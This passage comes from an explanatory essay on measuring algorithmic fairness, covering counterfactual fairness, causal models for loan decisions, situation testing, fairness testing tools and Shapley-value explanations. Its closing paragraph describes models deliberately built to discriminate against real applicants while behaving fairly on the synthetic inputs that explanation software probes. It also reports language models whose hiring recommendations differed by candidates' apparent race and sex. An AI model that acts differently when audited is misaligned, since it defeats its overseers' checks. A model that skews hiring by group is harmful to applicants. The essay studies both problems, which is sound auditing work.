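| 0 | 0 | 1 | accept | reject |

Suppose half the pupils of each sex at a school are better at mathematics and half at languages, but the school puts every boy in a mathematics course and every girl in a language course. Only pupils whose talent suits their course pass, and an employer hires everyone who passed. Half of each sex gets a job, yet every pupil would have had the opposite result had they been of the other sex.

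This program passes every check that assumes independence. It never reads A, so it satisfies noninterference. X is independent of A, so acceptance rates are equal and the fairness spread calculated from A and X is 0. But when the analyst holds U fixed instead of X, the spread is 1, its maximum.

If the equation were X = U, the records would look the same, but the program would be counterfactually fair. An experiment that assigned A at random wouldn't distinguish the two equations either, since half of each group would have X = 1 under both.

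Researchers often rule out such cases by assuming faithfulness, which means that if two variables are statistically independent, no open causal route connects them, either directly or through a common cause. The usual justification is that an influence stays hidden only if its effects cancel exactly, which would be very unlikely. For example, if 60% of people had U = 1, the program would accept 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and the influence of A would be visible.

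But a near-cancellation can be just as misleading. If 51% of people had U = 1, the acceptance rates would be 51% and 49%. An auditor with 1,000 records from each group would probably miss the gap, but changing anyone's attribute would still reverse their decision.

Cancellation can also be deliberate. Silva points out that forcing a prediction to be independent of the attribute is like creating an unfaithful distribution. The age-adjusted loan program does this with its two thresholds. An analyst who assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude from the equal rates that age doesn't influence the decisions.

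*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that faithfulness can fail outside constructed examples. The researchers used an AI image editor to change visible sex characteristics, such as facial hair and jawline, in photographs of faces. They kept the edits that human annotators accepted and counted how often these changed a classifier's prediction. They also measured the gap between the sexes in equalized odds, which compares people with the same true label.

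A classifier trained in the ordinary way to detect smiling on the LFW dataset had a gap of 7.7 percentage points, and the edits changed 18.1% of its answers. A training method that aims to equalise groups cut the gap to 2.2 points, but the edits still changed 16.1% of the answers. Jung and colleagues infer that faithfulness does not hold, because the statistical link nearly disappeared while the causal influence remained.

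This is weaker evidence than the coin example, because faithfulness concerns exact independence and a gap of 2.2 points is not zero. On a second dataset, CelebA, the same method improved both measures, cutting the gap from 47.1 to 19.0 points and the changed answers from 10.3% to 4.6%.

### One set of records, several counterfactuals

Teuber and Beckert's spreads of 0.27 and 0.23 for the two loan programs depend on their assumption that a person's postal codes at the two ages are independent draws. No records can test this assumption. Following applicants as they grow older would show how people move over time, but not where they would live today if they had been born earlier.

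Other assumptions fit the same records. The table keeps both programs, all incomes and both ranges of postal codes unchanged, and varies only how a person's luck carries over from one age to the other.

| A person's postal codes at the two ages | Spread, score-only | Spread, age-adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 131/490 = 0.27 | 112/490 = 0.23 |
| Same position in both ranges | 13/70 = 0.19 | 0 |
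| Reversed position | 25/70 = 0.36 | 24/70 = 0.34 |
| Same code where possible | 13/70 = 0.19 | 20/70 = 0.29 |

Suppose people keep the same relative position when their age changes, so someone with the worst code available to younger people would also have the worst one available to older people. Everyone's score is then two points higher at the older age. The age-adjusted program's thresholds also differ by two points, so nobody's decision changes and the program is counterfactually fair. The score-only program changes its decision for the 13 of 70 combinations in which the younger score is 6 or 7.

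With reversed positions, an applicant who has the best postal code at one age would have the worst at the other. An applicant with an income of 6 and a postal code of 3 when younger would score 9, but only 5 when older. Both programs change many decisions, and adjusting for age hardly helps.

The last row assumes that most people would live in the same place at any age. Codes −1 to 3 are available to both age groups, so people there keep their code. Those who would live in codes −3 and −2 when younger would live in codes 5 and 4, respectively, when older. Under this assumption, the age-adjusted program is the less fair of the two. In half of its 20 changed decisions, the applicant's score is 6 or 7 at either age, and the lender approves the applicant only at the younger age.

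The age-adjusted program has the lower spread under three of these assumptions, by very different margins, and the higher spread under the fourth. The approval rates are the same in every row. If age mainly leads some people to move to better districts while everyone else stays where they are, the last row may be the most realistic. The published reversal in fairness spread is therefore less secure than the reversal in approval rates.

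Silva makes the same point for continuous inputs. Suppose X is normally distributed in each group, and a program converts it to

Ŷ = (X − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the person's own group. Ŷ has the same distribution in both groups, so approving everyone above some cut-off satisfies demographic parity. Let ρ be the correlation between the value of X a person would have in one group and the value they would have in the other. If a person's result is z, their result in the other group would be normally distributed with mean ρz and variance 1 − ρ². It is certain to equal z only if ρ = 1.

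Suppose the lender approves everyone above their own group's average, and an applicant is one standard deviation above it. If this applicant had belonged to the other group, their chance of approval would have been 100% if ρ is 1, 72% if it is 0.5, 50% if it is 0 and 0% if it is −1. Neither records nor experiments can reveal ρ, because nobody has both values.

In the loan example, ρ is 1 for the same position, 0 for independent draws and −1 for reversed positions. When people keep the same code where possible, ρ is about −0.29. The age-adjusted program ranks behind in this case, although it ranks ahead at both a lower and a higher value of ρ, so knowing ρ would not be enough to determine the ranking.

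The verdict can also depend on how much of a person's luck the analyst holds fixed. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) treats part of each person's data as noise, such as a noisy neighbour who disrupts a pupil's homework, and redraws it for the counterfactual. Counterfactual fairness then reduces to demographic parity among people who share the part that is not noise. If postal code is noise and income is not, the age-adjusted program passes this test, because it approves the same share of both age groups at every income. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, which keeps the facts about each person, the same program and the same independent draws give a spread of 0.23. Redrawing a distraction on one evening makes sense, but redrawing where a person lives is harder to defend.

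### When a common cause creates the link

In all four assumptions, age influences where people live. If the link instead comes only from a common cause, such as the family's move to a mining town in the earlier example, the lender's records can still be exactly the same, including the two-point difference in average scores.

Changing an applicant's age would now leave their address and score unchanged. The score-only program therefore has a spread of 0 and is counterfactually fair, although its 19-point gap in approval rates remains. The age-adjusted program would change its decision for everyone who scores 6 or 7, which gives a spread of 0.19. These spreads are the same as in the population with shuffled ages, so the two programs rank as they did under independence, even though age and score are strongly linked.

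An ideal experiment could distinguish this case from the earlier ones. If age influences address, making everyone 60 or over would raise the score-only program's approval rate to 40%, and making everyone under 60 would lower it to 21%. If age and address only share a common cause, the rate would be 29% either way.

Calling the score-only program fair in this case might seem wrong, since younger applicants still lose out because of when their families arrived. The analyst can make the family's date of arrival a protected attribute too, as Kusner and colleagues suggested for a mother's race. Silva, a co-author of that paper, stresses that this was never a requirement. Counterfactual fairness allows a program to use the causes of a protected attribute, and people have to decide whether those causes also deserve protection.

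Jung and colleagues found something similar in image classifiers trained to detect blond hair on CelebA. One method trained the classifier to give the same answer before and after an edit to a person's sex characteristics. The share of answers that changed after such edits fell from 10.3% to 2.5%, but the gap between the sexes rose from 47.1 to 51.0 points. Jung and colleagues attribute this to features such as hair length, which is correlated with sex characteristics like beards but not caused by them. Editing hair length changed 20.4% of this classifier's answers, compared with 15.3% after ordinary training. Another method, designed to reduce reliance on such features, lowered the gap to 13.2 points, and edits to sex characteristics changed 4.4% of the resulting classifier's answers.

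A lender who believes that age influences address and a regulator who believes that a common cause influences both could look at the same records and disagree about whether the score-only program is counterfactually fair. *Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) describes such disagreements formally. Two parties with different causal models can even disagree about demographic parity, if their models imply different populations. The lender and the regulator would at least agree on the approval rates, which they can check against the records.

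### Does counterfactual fairness reduce to demographic parity?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two definitions are nearly equivalent. If they were right, an analyst could compare approval rates without needing a causal model. Silva wrote his paper partly to refute their argument.

They agree that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in simple cases. The proof has two steps:

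```
approval rate of group 1
  = approval rate group 1 would have had as group 2   (counterfactual fairness)
  = approval rate of group 2                          (equal background variables)
```

The last step requires the background variables to have the same distribution in both groups. Rosenblatt and Witter assume this, noting that nothing influences the protected attribute in any of the causal models they know of. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves the same implication for a well-known case of possible sex discrimination in university admissions, also assuming no hidden common cause. The implication can fail when the distributions differ, as it does for the lender with the mining town, whose score-only program is counterfactually fair but has a 19-point gap.

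The dispute is about the converse, whether demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any program that satisfies demographic parity and define a new background variable equal to its output. They then define a new program that returns this variable, so it makes the same decisions as the original. In the resulting causal model, the attribute does not influence the background variable, so changing the attribute never changes the decision, and the new program is counterfactually fair.

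An analyst using the same procedure would certify the employer in the school example. The analyst would call a pass "merit", observe that merit is equally common among boys and girls, and conclude that nobody's result would have differed if they had been of the other sex, when in fact everyone's would have. Silva calls this error reification because it treats a mathematical construct as a real cause.

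The dispute depends on who gets to choose the causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter write that they start with only a predictor and "can build a causal model of our choice". They also acknowledge an earlier proof that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness once someone has specified the causal model. Silva treats a causal model as a claim about how the data arose, so the analyst has to defend it. He argues that for any program that satisfies parity, an adversary could describe a world that fits the data equally well but in which the program is not counterfactually fair.

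Both results can therefore be true. Every program that satisfies parity is counterfactually fair in some causal model, but not necessarily in the one that describes its applicants. Since an audit is about real applicants, Silva's argument is stronger, and "basically" in the other paper's title overstates the result. Some later work has missed the distinction. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites the equivalence as established and rejects counterfactual fairness partly for that reason.

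Parity does imply counterfactual fairness if people would keep the same position relative to their group, as in the second row of the loan table. Many textbook models assume this. In X = A + ε, for example, each person's error term ε stays the same whatever their group. Silva sums up that strong causal assumptions can make parity sufficient, but that the conclusion of fairness then depends on those assumptions.

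If there is no common cause, unequal approval rates are enough to prove that a program is not counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues noted in their original paper that when the records fully determine the background variables, a program that uses only those variables must satisfy parity. If it doesn't, the causal model is wrong.

Rosenblatt and Witter applied this check to one of Kusner and colleagues' methods, using data on law students. The method predicts each student's grades and test scores from race and sex and treats what is left over as the background variable. The leftover part of the admission test score differed between groups far more than chance could explain, and so did the final predictions. Rosenblatt and Witter say the method only ostensibly achieves counterfactual fairness. Silva replies that a poor causal model is a problem with the application, not the definition.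 In either case, comparing group distributions was enough to expose the problem, though equal distributions would not have shown that the model was right.

### Working with an uncertain causal model

An analyst who can't justify a single causal model can sometimes give bounds. Suppose age influences postal code, the two share no common cause, and income stays fixed. Then the score-only program's spread must be between 0.19 and 0.36, and the age-adjusted program's between 0 and 0.34, however luck carries over from one age to the other. The score-only program's range excludes zero, so it is not counterfactually fair under any assumption about luck. But the ranges overlap, so the bounds don't show which program is fairer. Silva recommends more research on such bounds.

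Sensitivity analysis instead measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose age influences address for some applicants, while a common cause produces the same link for the rest. With independent draws, the age-adjusted program has the lower spread only if the first group includes more than about 83% of applicants. If people keep the same position, 51% is enough, and with reversed positions the figure is 93%. If people keep the same code where possible, the score-only program has the lower spread regardless of the first group's size.

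Researchers have developed such methods for larger models. Rosenblatt and Witter mention work by Kilbertus and colleagues (2020) on how sensitive counterfactual fairness is to unmeasured common causes. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) cites later studies that also found fairness conclusions sensitive to hidden causes, and others that allow for errors in the causal graph.

Causal discovery algorithms search for causal graphs that could explain the statistical dependences in a dataset. Many rely on faithfulness, so in the coin example they would leave out the arrow from A to X. The algorithms also differ in their assumptions about hidden common causes and in how they score candidate graphs.

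Zanna and colleagues ran three widely used algorithms on the Adult census data and looked for directed paths from protected attributes to the outcome, income.

| Algorithm | Paths to income |
|---|---|
| PC | A direct path from sex, and indirect ones through marital status, type of employer, working hours and other variables |
| GES | A direct path from sex, but none from race |
| FCI | Only one fully directed path, from marital status |

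FCI allows for hidden common causes and often leaves the direction of an arrow open, which helps explain why it found so little. No fully directed path from a protected attribute to income appeared in all three graphs. An auditor who used only GES might report that race has no causal effect on income, when the result shows only that one algorithm found no path among the variables in the dataset, which omits factors such as inherited wealth and discrimination by employers.

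Zanna and colleagues did not treat the three graphs as equally credible, and they did not calculate a fairness measure from any of them. Background knowledge could resolve some of the disagreement, since working hours can't influence age. Von Kügelgen and colleagues used such knowledge with the same dataset by adopting a graph from earlier research. That graph has sex, age and nationality influencing education and marital status. But a graph chosen by experts is also an assumption, and even a correct graph would not show how a person's luck carries over to the counterfactual.

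Zanna and colleagues propose attaching a short document, called a Causal Card, to a claim about fairness so that such uncertainty isn't lost between the analysis and the final decision. The card has six parts, shown here with a condensed version of their entries for the Adult data.

| Part of the card | Entry for the Adult data |
|---|---|
| Decision context and claim | Whether protected attributes have identifiable causal paths to income |
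| Causal representation | Three graphs learned from the same variables |
| Assumptions and omissions | Structure inferred from observational data, with no direct measure of discrimination, inherited wealth or unequal access to education |
| Stability | Paths differ between the algorithms |
| Status of the claim | Assumption-sensitive or unresolved |
| Response | Make no categorical claim about a discriminatory path from any single graph |

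The status applies to a particular claim rather than to a whole model. In the loan example, a card could list the score-only program's 19-point gap in approval rates as stable, because every causal model that fits the records implies it. The claim that this program violates counterfactual fairness would be sensitive to the assumption that there is no common cause. The claim that the age-adjusted program has a lower fairness spread would be unresolved without evidence about why older applicants live in higher-ranked postal codes.

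Zanna and colleagues have not tested whether auditors would use the cards or whether the cards would change any decisions. They also give no general rule for deciding which causal models are plausible enough to include. That choice could determine the outcome for the two loan programs. A lender that wanted to defend the age-adjusted program could leave out the possibility that most people would live in the same place at any age, and the card would then show the program's lower spread as more stable than it is.

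## Discrimination tests that change one attribute and hold the rest fixed

A court that hears a discrimination claim usually starts with a comparison between two people rather than a causal model. The complainant brings the claim, and the comparator is someone in a similar situation who lacks the complainant's protected trait. The court asks whether the organisation treated the comparator better or, if the comparator is hypothetical, would have done so.

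Under EU law, a complainant needs enough evidence for a judge to presume discrimination, as Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024) explain in *Mutatis Mutandis*. The organisation must then rebut that presumption or, if its rule is neutral on its face, justify the rule. The outcome therefore depends heavily on who counts as similar to the complainant. In the paper's example, a university denies tenure to Clara, a mother with 12 published papers, and to Mike, who also has 12, but grants it to Vincent, who has 18. If motherhood reduced Clara's output by about six papers, the question is whether to compare her with Mike or Vincent.

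### One applicant, two answers

Choosing between Mike and Vincent means choosing between two tests. An all-else-equal test changes the protected attribute and holds every other input fixed. An adjusted test also changes the inputs that the attribute influences. P(g, u) denotes the decision on a person in group g with other inputs u, and u′ denotes the inputs that this person would have had in group g′ under a causal model.

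```
all-else-equal test:  compare P(g, u) with P(g′, u)
adjusted test:        compare P(g, u) with P(g′, u′)
```

Álvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, illustrate the difference with data from an invented bank. The bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the account balance exceeds 225,000, and it does not use the applicant's sex. In the causal model, however, being a woman lowers salary by $15,000 on average. It also lowers the balance by $5,700, mostly because people with lower salaries save less. The model they fitted to the data estimates the two effects at $15,796 and $5,904.

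Take a woman with a salary of $86,000 and a balance of $24,700.

| Profile | Salary | Balance | Points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | $86,000 | $24,700 | 209,500 | refuse |
| Man in the all-else-equal test | $86,000 | $24,700 | 209,500 | refuse |
| Man in the adjusted test | $101,796 | $30,604 | 254,816 | approve |

The all-else-equal test shows no discrimination, while the adjusted test shows that she would have got the loan as a man. The adjustment adds 45,316 points, so the tests give different results for every woman with between about 179,700 and 225,000 points. They give the same result for Álvarez and Ruggieri's own sample applicant, who earns $35,000 and would be refused either way.

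Holding salary and balance fixed would answer the second question correctly only if sex had no effect on them. An all-else-equal test gives the same result as an adjusted test whose causal model has no arrows from sex to the other inputs. Álvarez and Ruggieri write that the two comparators are the same when the attribute and the other inputs are independent. This is true if "independent" means that the attribute has no causal effect on the other inputs, but statistical independence is not enough, as in the earlier school example.

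The all-else-equal test is still a legitimate way to check whether the program uses the attribute directly. It amounts to checking noninterference for one person at a time. It needs no causal model of the population, so a bank can't dismiss the result by disputing why women earn less. If the bank secretly required 10,000 more points from women, this test would reveal it.

A program can also fail the all-else-equal test but pass the adjusted test. The age-adjusted loan program approves an applicant in their fifties with a score of 7. It would refuse the same applicant if only their age changed to the sixties, so it fails the all-else-equal test. But suppose the applicant's postal code would have ranked two places higher at the older age. Their score would then have been 9 and the program would still have approved them, so it passes the adjusted test.

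The adjusted test is partly a response to the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who argues that race is not a separate feature that can change while the rest of a person's life stays the same.

### Counterfactual situation testing

In situation testing, investigators send out pairs of people who are alike except for one trait and see whether, say, a landlord treats them differently. A database version published in 2011 instead searches past decisions for people who resemble the complainant. Álvarez and Ruggieri created an adjusted test by changing one step of that search. The adjusted test works as follows for a woman whom a bank refused.

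1. Build her counterfactual profile by working out the salary and balance she would have had as a man.
2. Find the k women whose inputs are closest to her actual profile.
3. Find the k men whose inputs are closest to her counterfactual profile. Standard situation testing looks for men close to her actual profile.
4. Subtract the men's refusal rate from the women's. A positive difference is potential evidence of discrimination.

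To measure closeness, the method divides the difference in each numerical input by that input's range and averages the results. It then checks whether chance could explain the difference in refusal rates. With refusal rates p for the women and q for the men, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is

p − q − 1.645 × √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / k).

The method can also count the complainant and her counterfactual among their neighbours, which makes each group one larger. For one woman in the bank's data, the bank refused 13 of the 16 women and none of the 16 men. The difference in refusal rates is 0.81 and its lower limit is 0.65, so chance is an unlikely explanation. For another woman, the bank refused all 16 women and 15 of the 16 men. The difference is 0.06 and its lower limit is −0.04, so it could easily be due to chance.

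In the journal version of *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2025) compared the methods on the bank's data and on a survey of 21,790 applicants to American law schools. The table shows how many people each method flagged, with 15 neighbours in each group. The last column shows how many people's own decision would change from refusal to acceptance in the causal model.

| Data and attribute | People tested | Standard situation testing | Counterfactual situation testing | Counterfactual fairness |
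|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, sex | 1,712 women | 55 | 288 | 376 |
| Law school, race | about 3,500 non-white applicants | 33 | 256 | 231 |
| Law school, sex | about 9,500 women | 77 | 78 | 56 |

Álvarez and Ruggieri used data on real law school applicants but invented the admission rule, basing it on the median grades and test scores at Yale, so the counts are not evidence about actual admissions. The adjusted test found far more cases of discrimination by race than the standard test did, but hardly any more by sex, probably because sex has little effect on grades and test scores in the causal model.

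Standard situation testing flagged 55 women even though the bank's rule ignores sex. A man with exactly the same salary and balance would get the same decision, so a test that used only exact matches would flag nobody. But the nearest men were not exact matches, because men's salaries in the invented data come in steps of $10,000 and women's in steps of $500. In the comparison groups for these 55 cases, the women averaged 224,837 points, just below the cut-off, and the men averaged 227,919, just above it.

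The same imprecision can favour women. When Álvarez and Ruggieri looked for women whom the bank treated better than similar men, standard situation testing found 45 and the adjusted test found none. They suggest that this casts doubt on the all-else-equal comparison. Poor matching is a simpler explanation, since 55 cases against women and 45 in their favour is about the split one would expect near a cut-off that ignores sex.

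Larger comparison groups make the matching worse. With 250 neighbours instead of 15, standard situation testing flagged 204 women and the adjusted test flagged 534. If the groups included everyone, both tests would compare the refusal rate of all women (60.9%) with that of all men (39.2%) and would flag every woman.

Álvarez and Ruggieri also report that their method detects discrimination in decisions that are counterfactually fair. With each woman and her counterfactual included in the groups, it flagged 420 women at the bank, 44 more than counterfactual fairness did. But the bank had approved all 44, so none of them had a refusal to complain about. The method flagged them because the bank had refused some of the women most like them, which may be useful evidence of a pattern.

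When an analyst can run the program that made the decisions, the neighbours add little to a test of whether one person's decision would have changed, because the analyst can enter the counterfactual profile and check the result. Neighbours matter more when people made the decisions, since they might not decide the same case the same way twice, or when a court wants to see a pattern.

### How far the results depend on the causal model

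Moving every woman to her counterfactual profile cut the women's refusal rate at the bank from 60.9% to 38.7%, almost the same as the men's. Álvarez and Ruggieri knew how the bank's data arose because they had written the equations, but a real auditor would have to estimate the effect of sex on salary. If the auditor estimated no effect on either input, no woman would have a claim. If the estimate were half the true effect for both inputs, the range of points in which decisions change would be half as wide, and by a rough calculation from the bank's equations, about 11% of women would have a claim instead of 22%.

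The law school results depend on a causal model from Kusner and colleagues. A method of this kind failed Rosenblatt and Witter's check on law school data, so the counterfactual profiles could be inaccurate. Álvarez and Ruggieri also assume that there are no hidden common causes, and they did not try other models.

Álvarez and Ruggieri think the parties and outside experts should agree on the causal model, since nobody can observe the true one. Agreement may be hard to reach in a lawsuit, because the bank would want a model in which sex has little effect on salary, and the complainant would want one in which the effect is large. Even with an agreed model, the outcome is nearly settled in advance if the model assumes that women are worse off on every input. Álvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that the test can then sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They reply that the result is only preliminary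 evidence, and that the bank could still defend its use of salary as a business need.

The 2025 version also covers claims based on race and sex together. Requiring separate evidence of discrimination on each ground flagged 8 non-white women among the law school applicants. Treating "non-white woman" as a single protected trait flagged those 8 and 122 more. Álvarez and Ruggieri see this as support for legal scholars who criticise EU law for recognising only claims with separate evidence on each ground.

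But race seems to explain most of the gap. For the additional 122 women, the average refusal rates in the test for race were 93% for the non-white group and 23% for the white group. In the test for sex, they were 96% and 94%. Many of these women could therefore have brought a claim based on race alone. The comparison supports the claim that requiring proof on both grounds is too strict more strongly than it supports the claim that the combination of race and sex causes a disadvantage of its own.

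### Using causes to guide a software test

Software engineers use all-else-equal tests to search for faults in learned programs. They count a fairness bug whenever two profiles that differ only in a protected attribute get different predictions. Such pairs are hard to find because there are so many possible profiles, about 4 × 10¹⁵ for one census dataset with 19 inputs. Existing tools search for them by starting from known profiles and altering the unprotected inputs, often at random.

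*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) presents CausalFT, which adds causal guidance to such tools. Suppose the program predicts income from the Adult census data and the protected attribute is age.

1. CausalFT learns a causal graph from the training data. Among the inputs that age directly influences, it picks the one with the largest estimated effect, which is marital status.
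2. It lets the two profiles in a pair differ in both age and marital status. It then holds those two inputs fixed while the existing tool alters the others.
3. It tries to match each resulting profile with a real record that differs only in age and gets a different prediction. Profiles with no such match don't count as bugs.

The idea is that age and marital status jointly affect the prediction, so varied combinations of the two are worth searching. The final test, in step 3, still changes one attribute and holds the rest fixed. CausalFT uses causal links to speed up the search for cases where the model directly uses a protected attribute, but it doesn't test whether a person's marital status would have been different at another age.

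Du and Chen added CausalFT to six existing tools and tested four kinds of model on eight datasets. They made 1,296 comparisons, covering 18 combinations of dataset and protected attribute and three measures of success. Tools with CausalFT did significantly better than the same tools without it in 1,209 comparisons, or 93%. In one test for sex discrimination on Dutch census data, CausalFT raised the number of profiles with bugs from 3,020 to 3,440 out of 10,000. But only one of the three measures counts bugs. The other two measure gaps between groups among the generated profiles, and a larger gap counts as a success.

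Du and Chen repeated the tests with an input chosen for its correlation with the protected attribute, to see whether causation mattered. CausalFT did better than this correlation-based method in 831 comparisons and about the same in 432. The two methods picked the same input in 432 comparisons, which equals the number of ties. When they picked different inputs, CausalFT did better 96% of the time.

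This is good evidence that the selection method works, but not that its causal graphs are right. In the Adult graph, age influences gender through marital status, which makes no sense as a causal claim. An incorrect graph can still help a search find bugs, and step 3 checks every bug independently of the graph. An adjusted test has no such safeguard, so an error in its causal model changes the verdict.

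### Impossible profiles

Changing one input can produce a record of a person who could not exist. If an auditor changes only the sex in the record of a woman on maternity leave, the result is a man on maternity leave, and the program's output for him may be meaningless. CausalFT limits each input to values seen in the data but, by design, does not restrict how the protected attribute combines with other inputs, on the grounds that such restrictions may themselves be discriminatory.

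An auditor who discards impossible profiles can instead miss unfair decisions. Cooper and Bousdira describe an employer that gives a bonus only to men, in a country where only women can take three months of parental leave. No man could have the same record as a woman who took the leave, so an all-else-equal test can't show that denying her the bonus was unfair.

Cooper and Bousdira therefore look for a fair explanation of the decision, one that contains no protected attribute, as in their adoption example. In full, an explanation must guarantee the decision for every possible profile that shares its facts. It can't include an unnecessary fact, and it can't cover only some of the cases that another explanation covers. They compare three definitions of a fair program:

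- **Constrained unawareness:** any two possible profiles with the same unprotected inputs get the same decision.
- **Existential fairness:** every decision has at least one fair explanation.
- **Universal fairness:** every explanation of every decision is fair.

Universal fairness implies existential fairness, which in turn implies constrained unawareness. Another of their examples shows why the weakest definition may not be enough. A company lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave before or after a birth, but not if they work part-time and took both. Women who give birth must take both, and men who work part-time may not. For part-time employees who took leave, the outcomes are:

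| | Leave before birth only | Leave after birth only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time women | impossible | impossible | refuse |
| Part-time men | allow | allow | impossible |

The rule does not use sex, and it gives the same decision to any two possible profiles with the same leave and working hours. It satisfies constrained unawareness, yet it refuses every woman in the table and allows every man.

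A woman who works part-time and took both periods of leave is refused. Working part-time and having taken both periods is enough to guarantee refusal, and so is being a woman who works part-time. The second explanation covers everyone the first does, plus part-time women who took no leave, so only the second counts. It includes her sex, so the decision is unfair.

Existential fairness can still miss a perfect proxy. If an unprotected input always equals the protected attribute, that input is a fair explanation for every decision made by a program that uses it. Universal fairness detects the proxy because the protected attribute explains each decision equally well.

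Most proxies are imperfect, and none of the three definitions can detect a link that is only statistical. Cooper and Bousdira prove that the definitions are equivalent when no constraint connects protected and unprotected inputs. So if every score is possible at every age, the score-only loan program satisfies all three definitions, even if high scores are much more common among older applicants.

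An adjusted test won't produce a man on maternity leave if its causal model includes the rules about who can take leave, because changing the sex then changes the leave too. The auditor has to decide what replaces maternity leave, such as ordinary parental leave or no leave, and the test's result may depend on that choice.

### Swapping names on résumés

Hiring experiments are among the best-known all-else-equal tests. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent American employers fictitious résumés with names typical of either white or Black people. Résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more replies. Auditors now run the same kind of test on language models, which is much cheaper because they can submit one résumé thousands of times.

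Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked several now-superseded models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, whether to interview candidates whose names suggested different races and sexes. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men.

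If an auditor tests a model on two sets of résumés that are identical apart from the names, and uses enough résumés to rule out chance, the names must have caused any difference in the results. Such a difference is strong evidence that the model uses information in names, but weaker evidence about which information, because a name can suggest several attributes, including age, religion and social class.

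The result does not show which group would get more interviews from a real pool of applicants, because real résumés differ between groups in ways that the experiment removes. A model could favour women's names and still select fewer women, for example if it also penalised career breaks and more women than men had them.

A gap of zero would not rule out the use of proxies either. Karvonen and Marks found that models also inferred race from details such as the college a candidate had attended. An auditor who swaps only the name leaves the college the same on both résumés, so its effect cancels out of the comparison. To swap the college too, the auditor would have to judge where the candidate would have studied if they were of another race, which would turn the audit into an adjusted test.

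Suppose Clara's university used a language model that recommended tenure for anyone with at least 15 papers. Replacing her name with Mike's would never change the recommendation, but it would change if we added the six papers she didn't publish because of motherhood.

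## Feature attributions and advice to rejected applicants

A rejected applicant may want to know which inputs led to the decision and what would have to change for the lender to say yes. A discrimination test answers neither question. Much of the software designed to answer them treats the inputs as independent, so its answers can mislead when the inputs are causally linked.

### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

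Shapley values are the most popular answer to the first question. They come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the participants. Here the participants are the program's inputs, and the proceeds are the difference between one person's prediction and the average prediction. The analyst starts from the average, reveals the person's inputs one at a time, and credits each input with the change it makes. The credit can depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders. With two inputs, A and X, the credit for A is

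φ(A) = ½ × [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v(A, X) − v(X)].

Here v is the average prediction when only the inputs in brackets are known, and v(∅) is the average when none are.

A program can't run with inputs missing, so the analyst has to fill them in. The marginal version draws the missing values from the whole population, whatever the known inputs are, while the conditional version draws them only from people who share the known inputs. The two versions agree when all inputs are independent.

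Suppose the protected attribute A is a fair coin flip, X always equals A, and the program approves people when X is 1, so f(A, X) = X. We want to explain the approval of someone with A = X = 1. The average prediction is 0.5 and this person's is 1, which leaves 0.5 to divide between A and X.

- **Marginal version:** if only A is known, X comes from the whole population and is 1 half the time, so v(A) = 0.5, the same as the average. If X is known, the prediction is 1. Revealing A therefore changes nothing in either order. A gets 0 and X gets 0.5.
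- **Conditional version:** everyone with A = 1 also has X = 1, so v(A) = 1. Whichever input comes first gets the full 0.5 and the other gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each input 0.25.
- **Causal-order version:** this uses the same conditional averages but allows only orders in which causes come before their effects. If A influences X, A must come first, so A gets 0.5 and X gets 0.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, introduced the causal-order version. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, instead keep both orders but calculate v by intervening on the known inputs. If A influences X, setting A to 1 makes X equal 1, and each input again gets 0.25. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) works through a similar pair of linked inputs and also gets 0.25 each. But if A and X only share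 a common cause, setting A doesn't change X, so A gets 0 and X gets 0.5.

### What a program reads and what an attribute brings about

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use the same coin example, with the inputs' roles swapped, to argue for the marginal version. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. The marginal version measures the effect of changing only the entered values, so it needs no causal model of the population. The conditional version can give credit to an input the program never reads.

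Rozenfeld's *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) adds that with two inputs, the conditional values are the average of the values for the two opposite causal orders. In the coin example, A gets 0.25, halfway between the 0.5 it would get if A influenced X and the 0 it would get if X influenced A. Rozenfeld, who works at the lender Capital One, concludes that the conditional version treats correlation as causation and that analysts should avoid it.

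Heskes and colleagues object that the marginal version can only show direct effects. In their example, a program predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature, which depends on the season. The marginal version gives the same explanation for an autumn day and a winter day that are both 13°C, although 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. The same objection applies when an applicant's sex lowered her salary. An attribution of zero to sex describes the program correctly but leaves out part of the reason she was refused.

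The marginal version also runs the program on impossible profiles, as all-else-equal tests sometimes do. Frye and colleagues give the example of someone who has never married but is recorded as a husband. Using such profiles makes the attributions easy to manipulate. In the coin example, a program that reads A instead of X would make the same decision for every real person, but the marginal version would give A the full 0.5. A developer could therefore move the credit from A to X without changing any decisions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites researchers who deliberately did something similar. Their models discriminated against realistic applicants but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that the explanation software generated, which made the explanations look fair.

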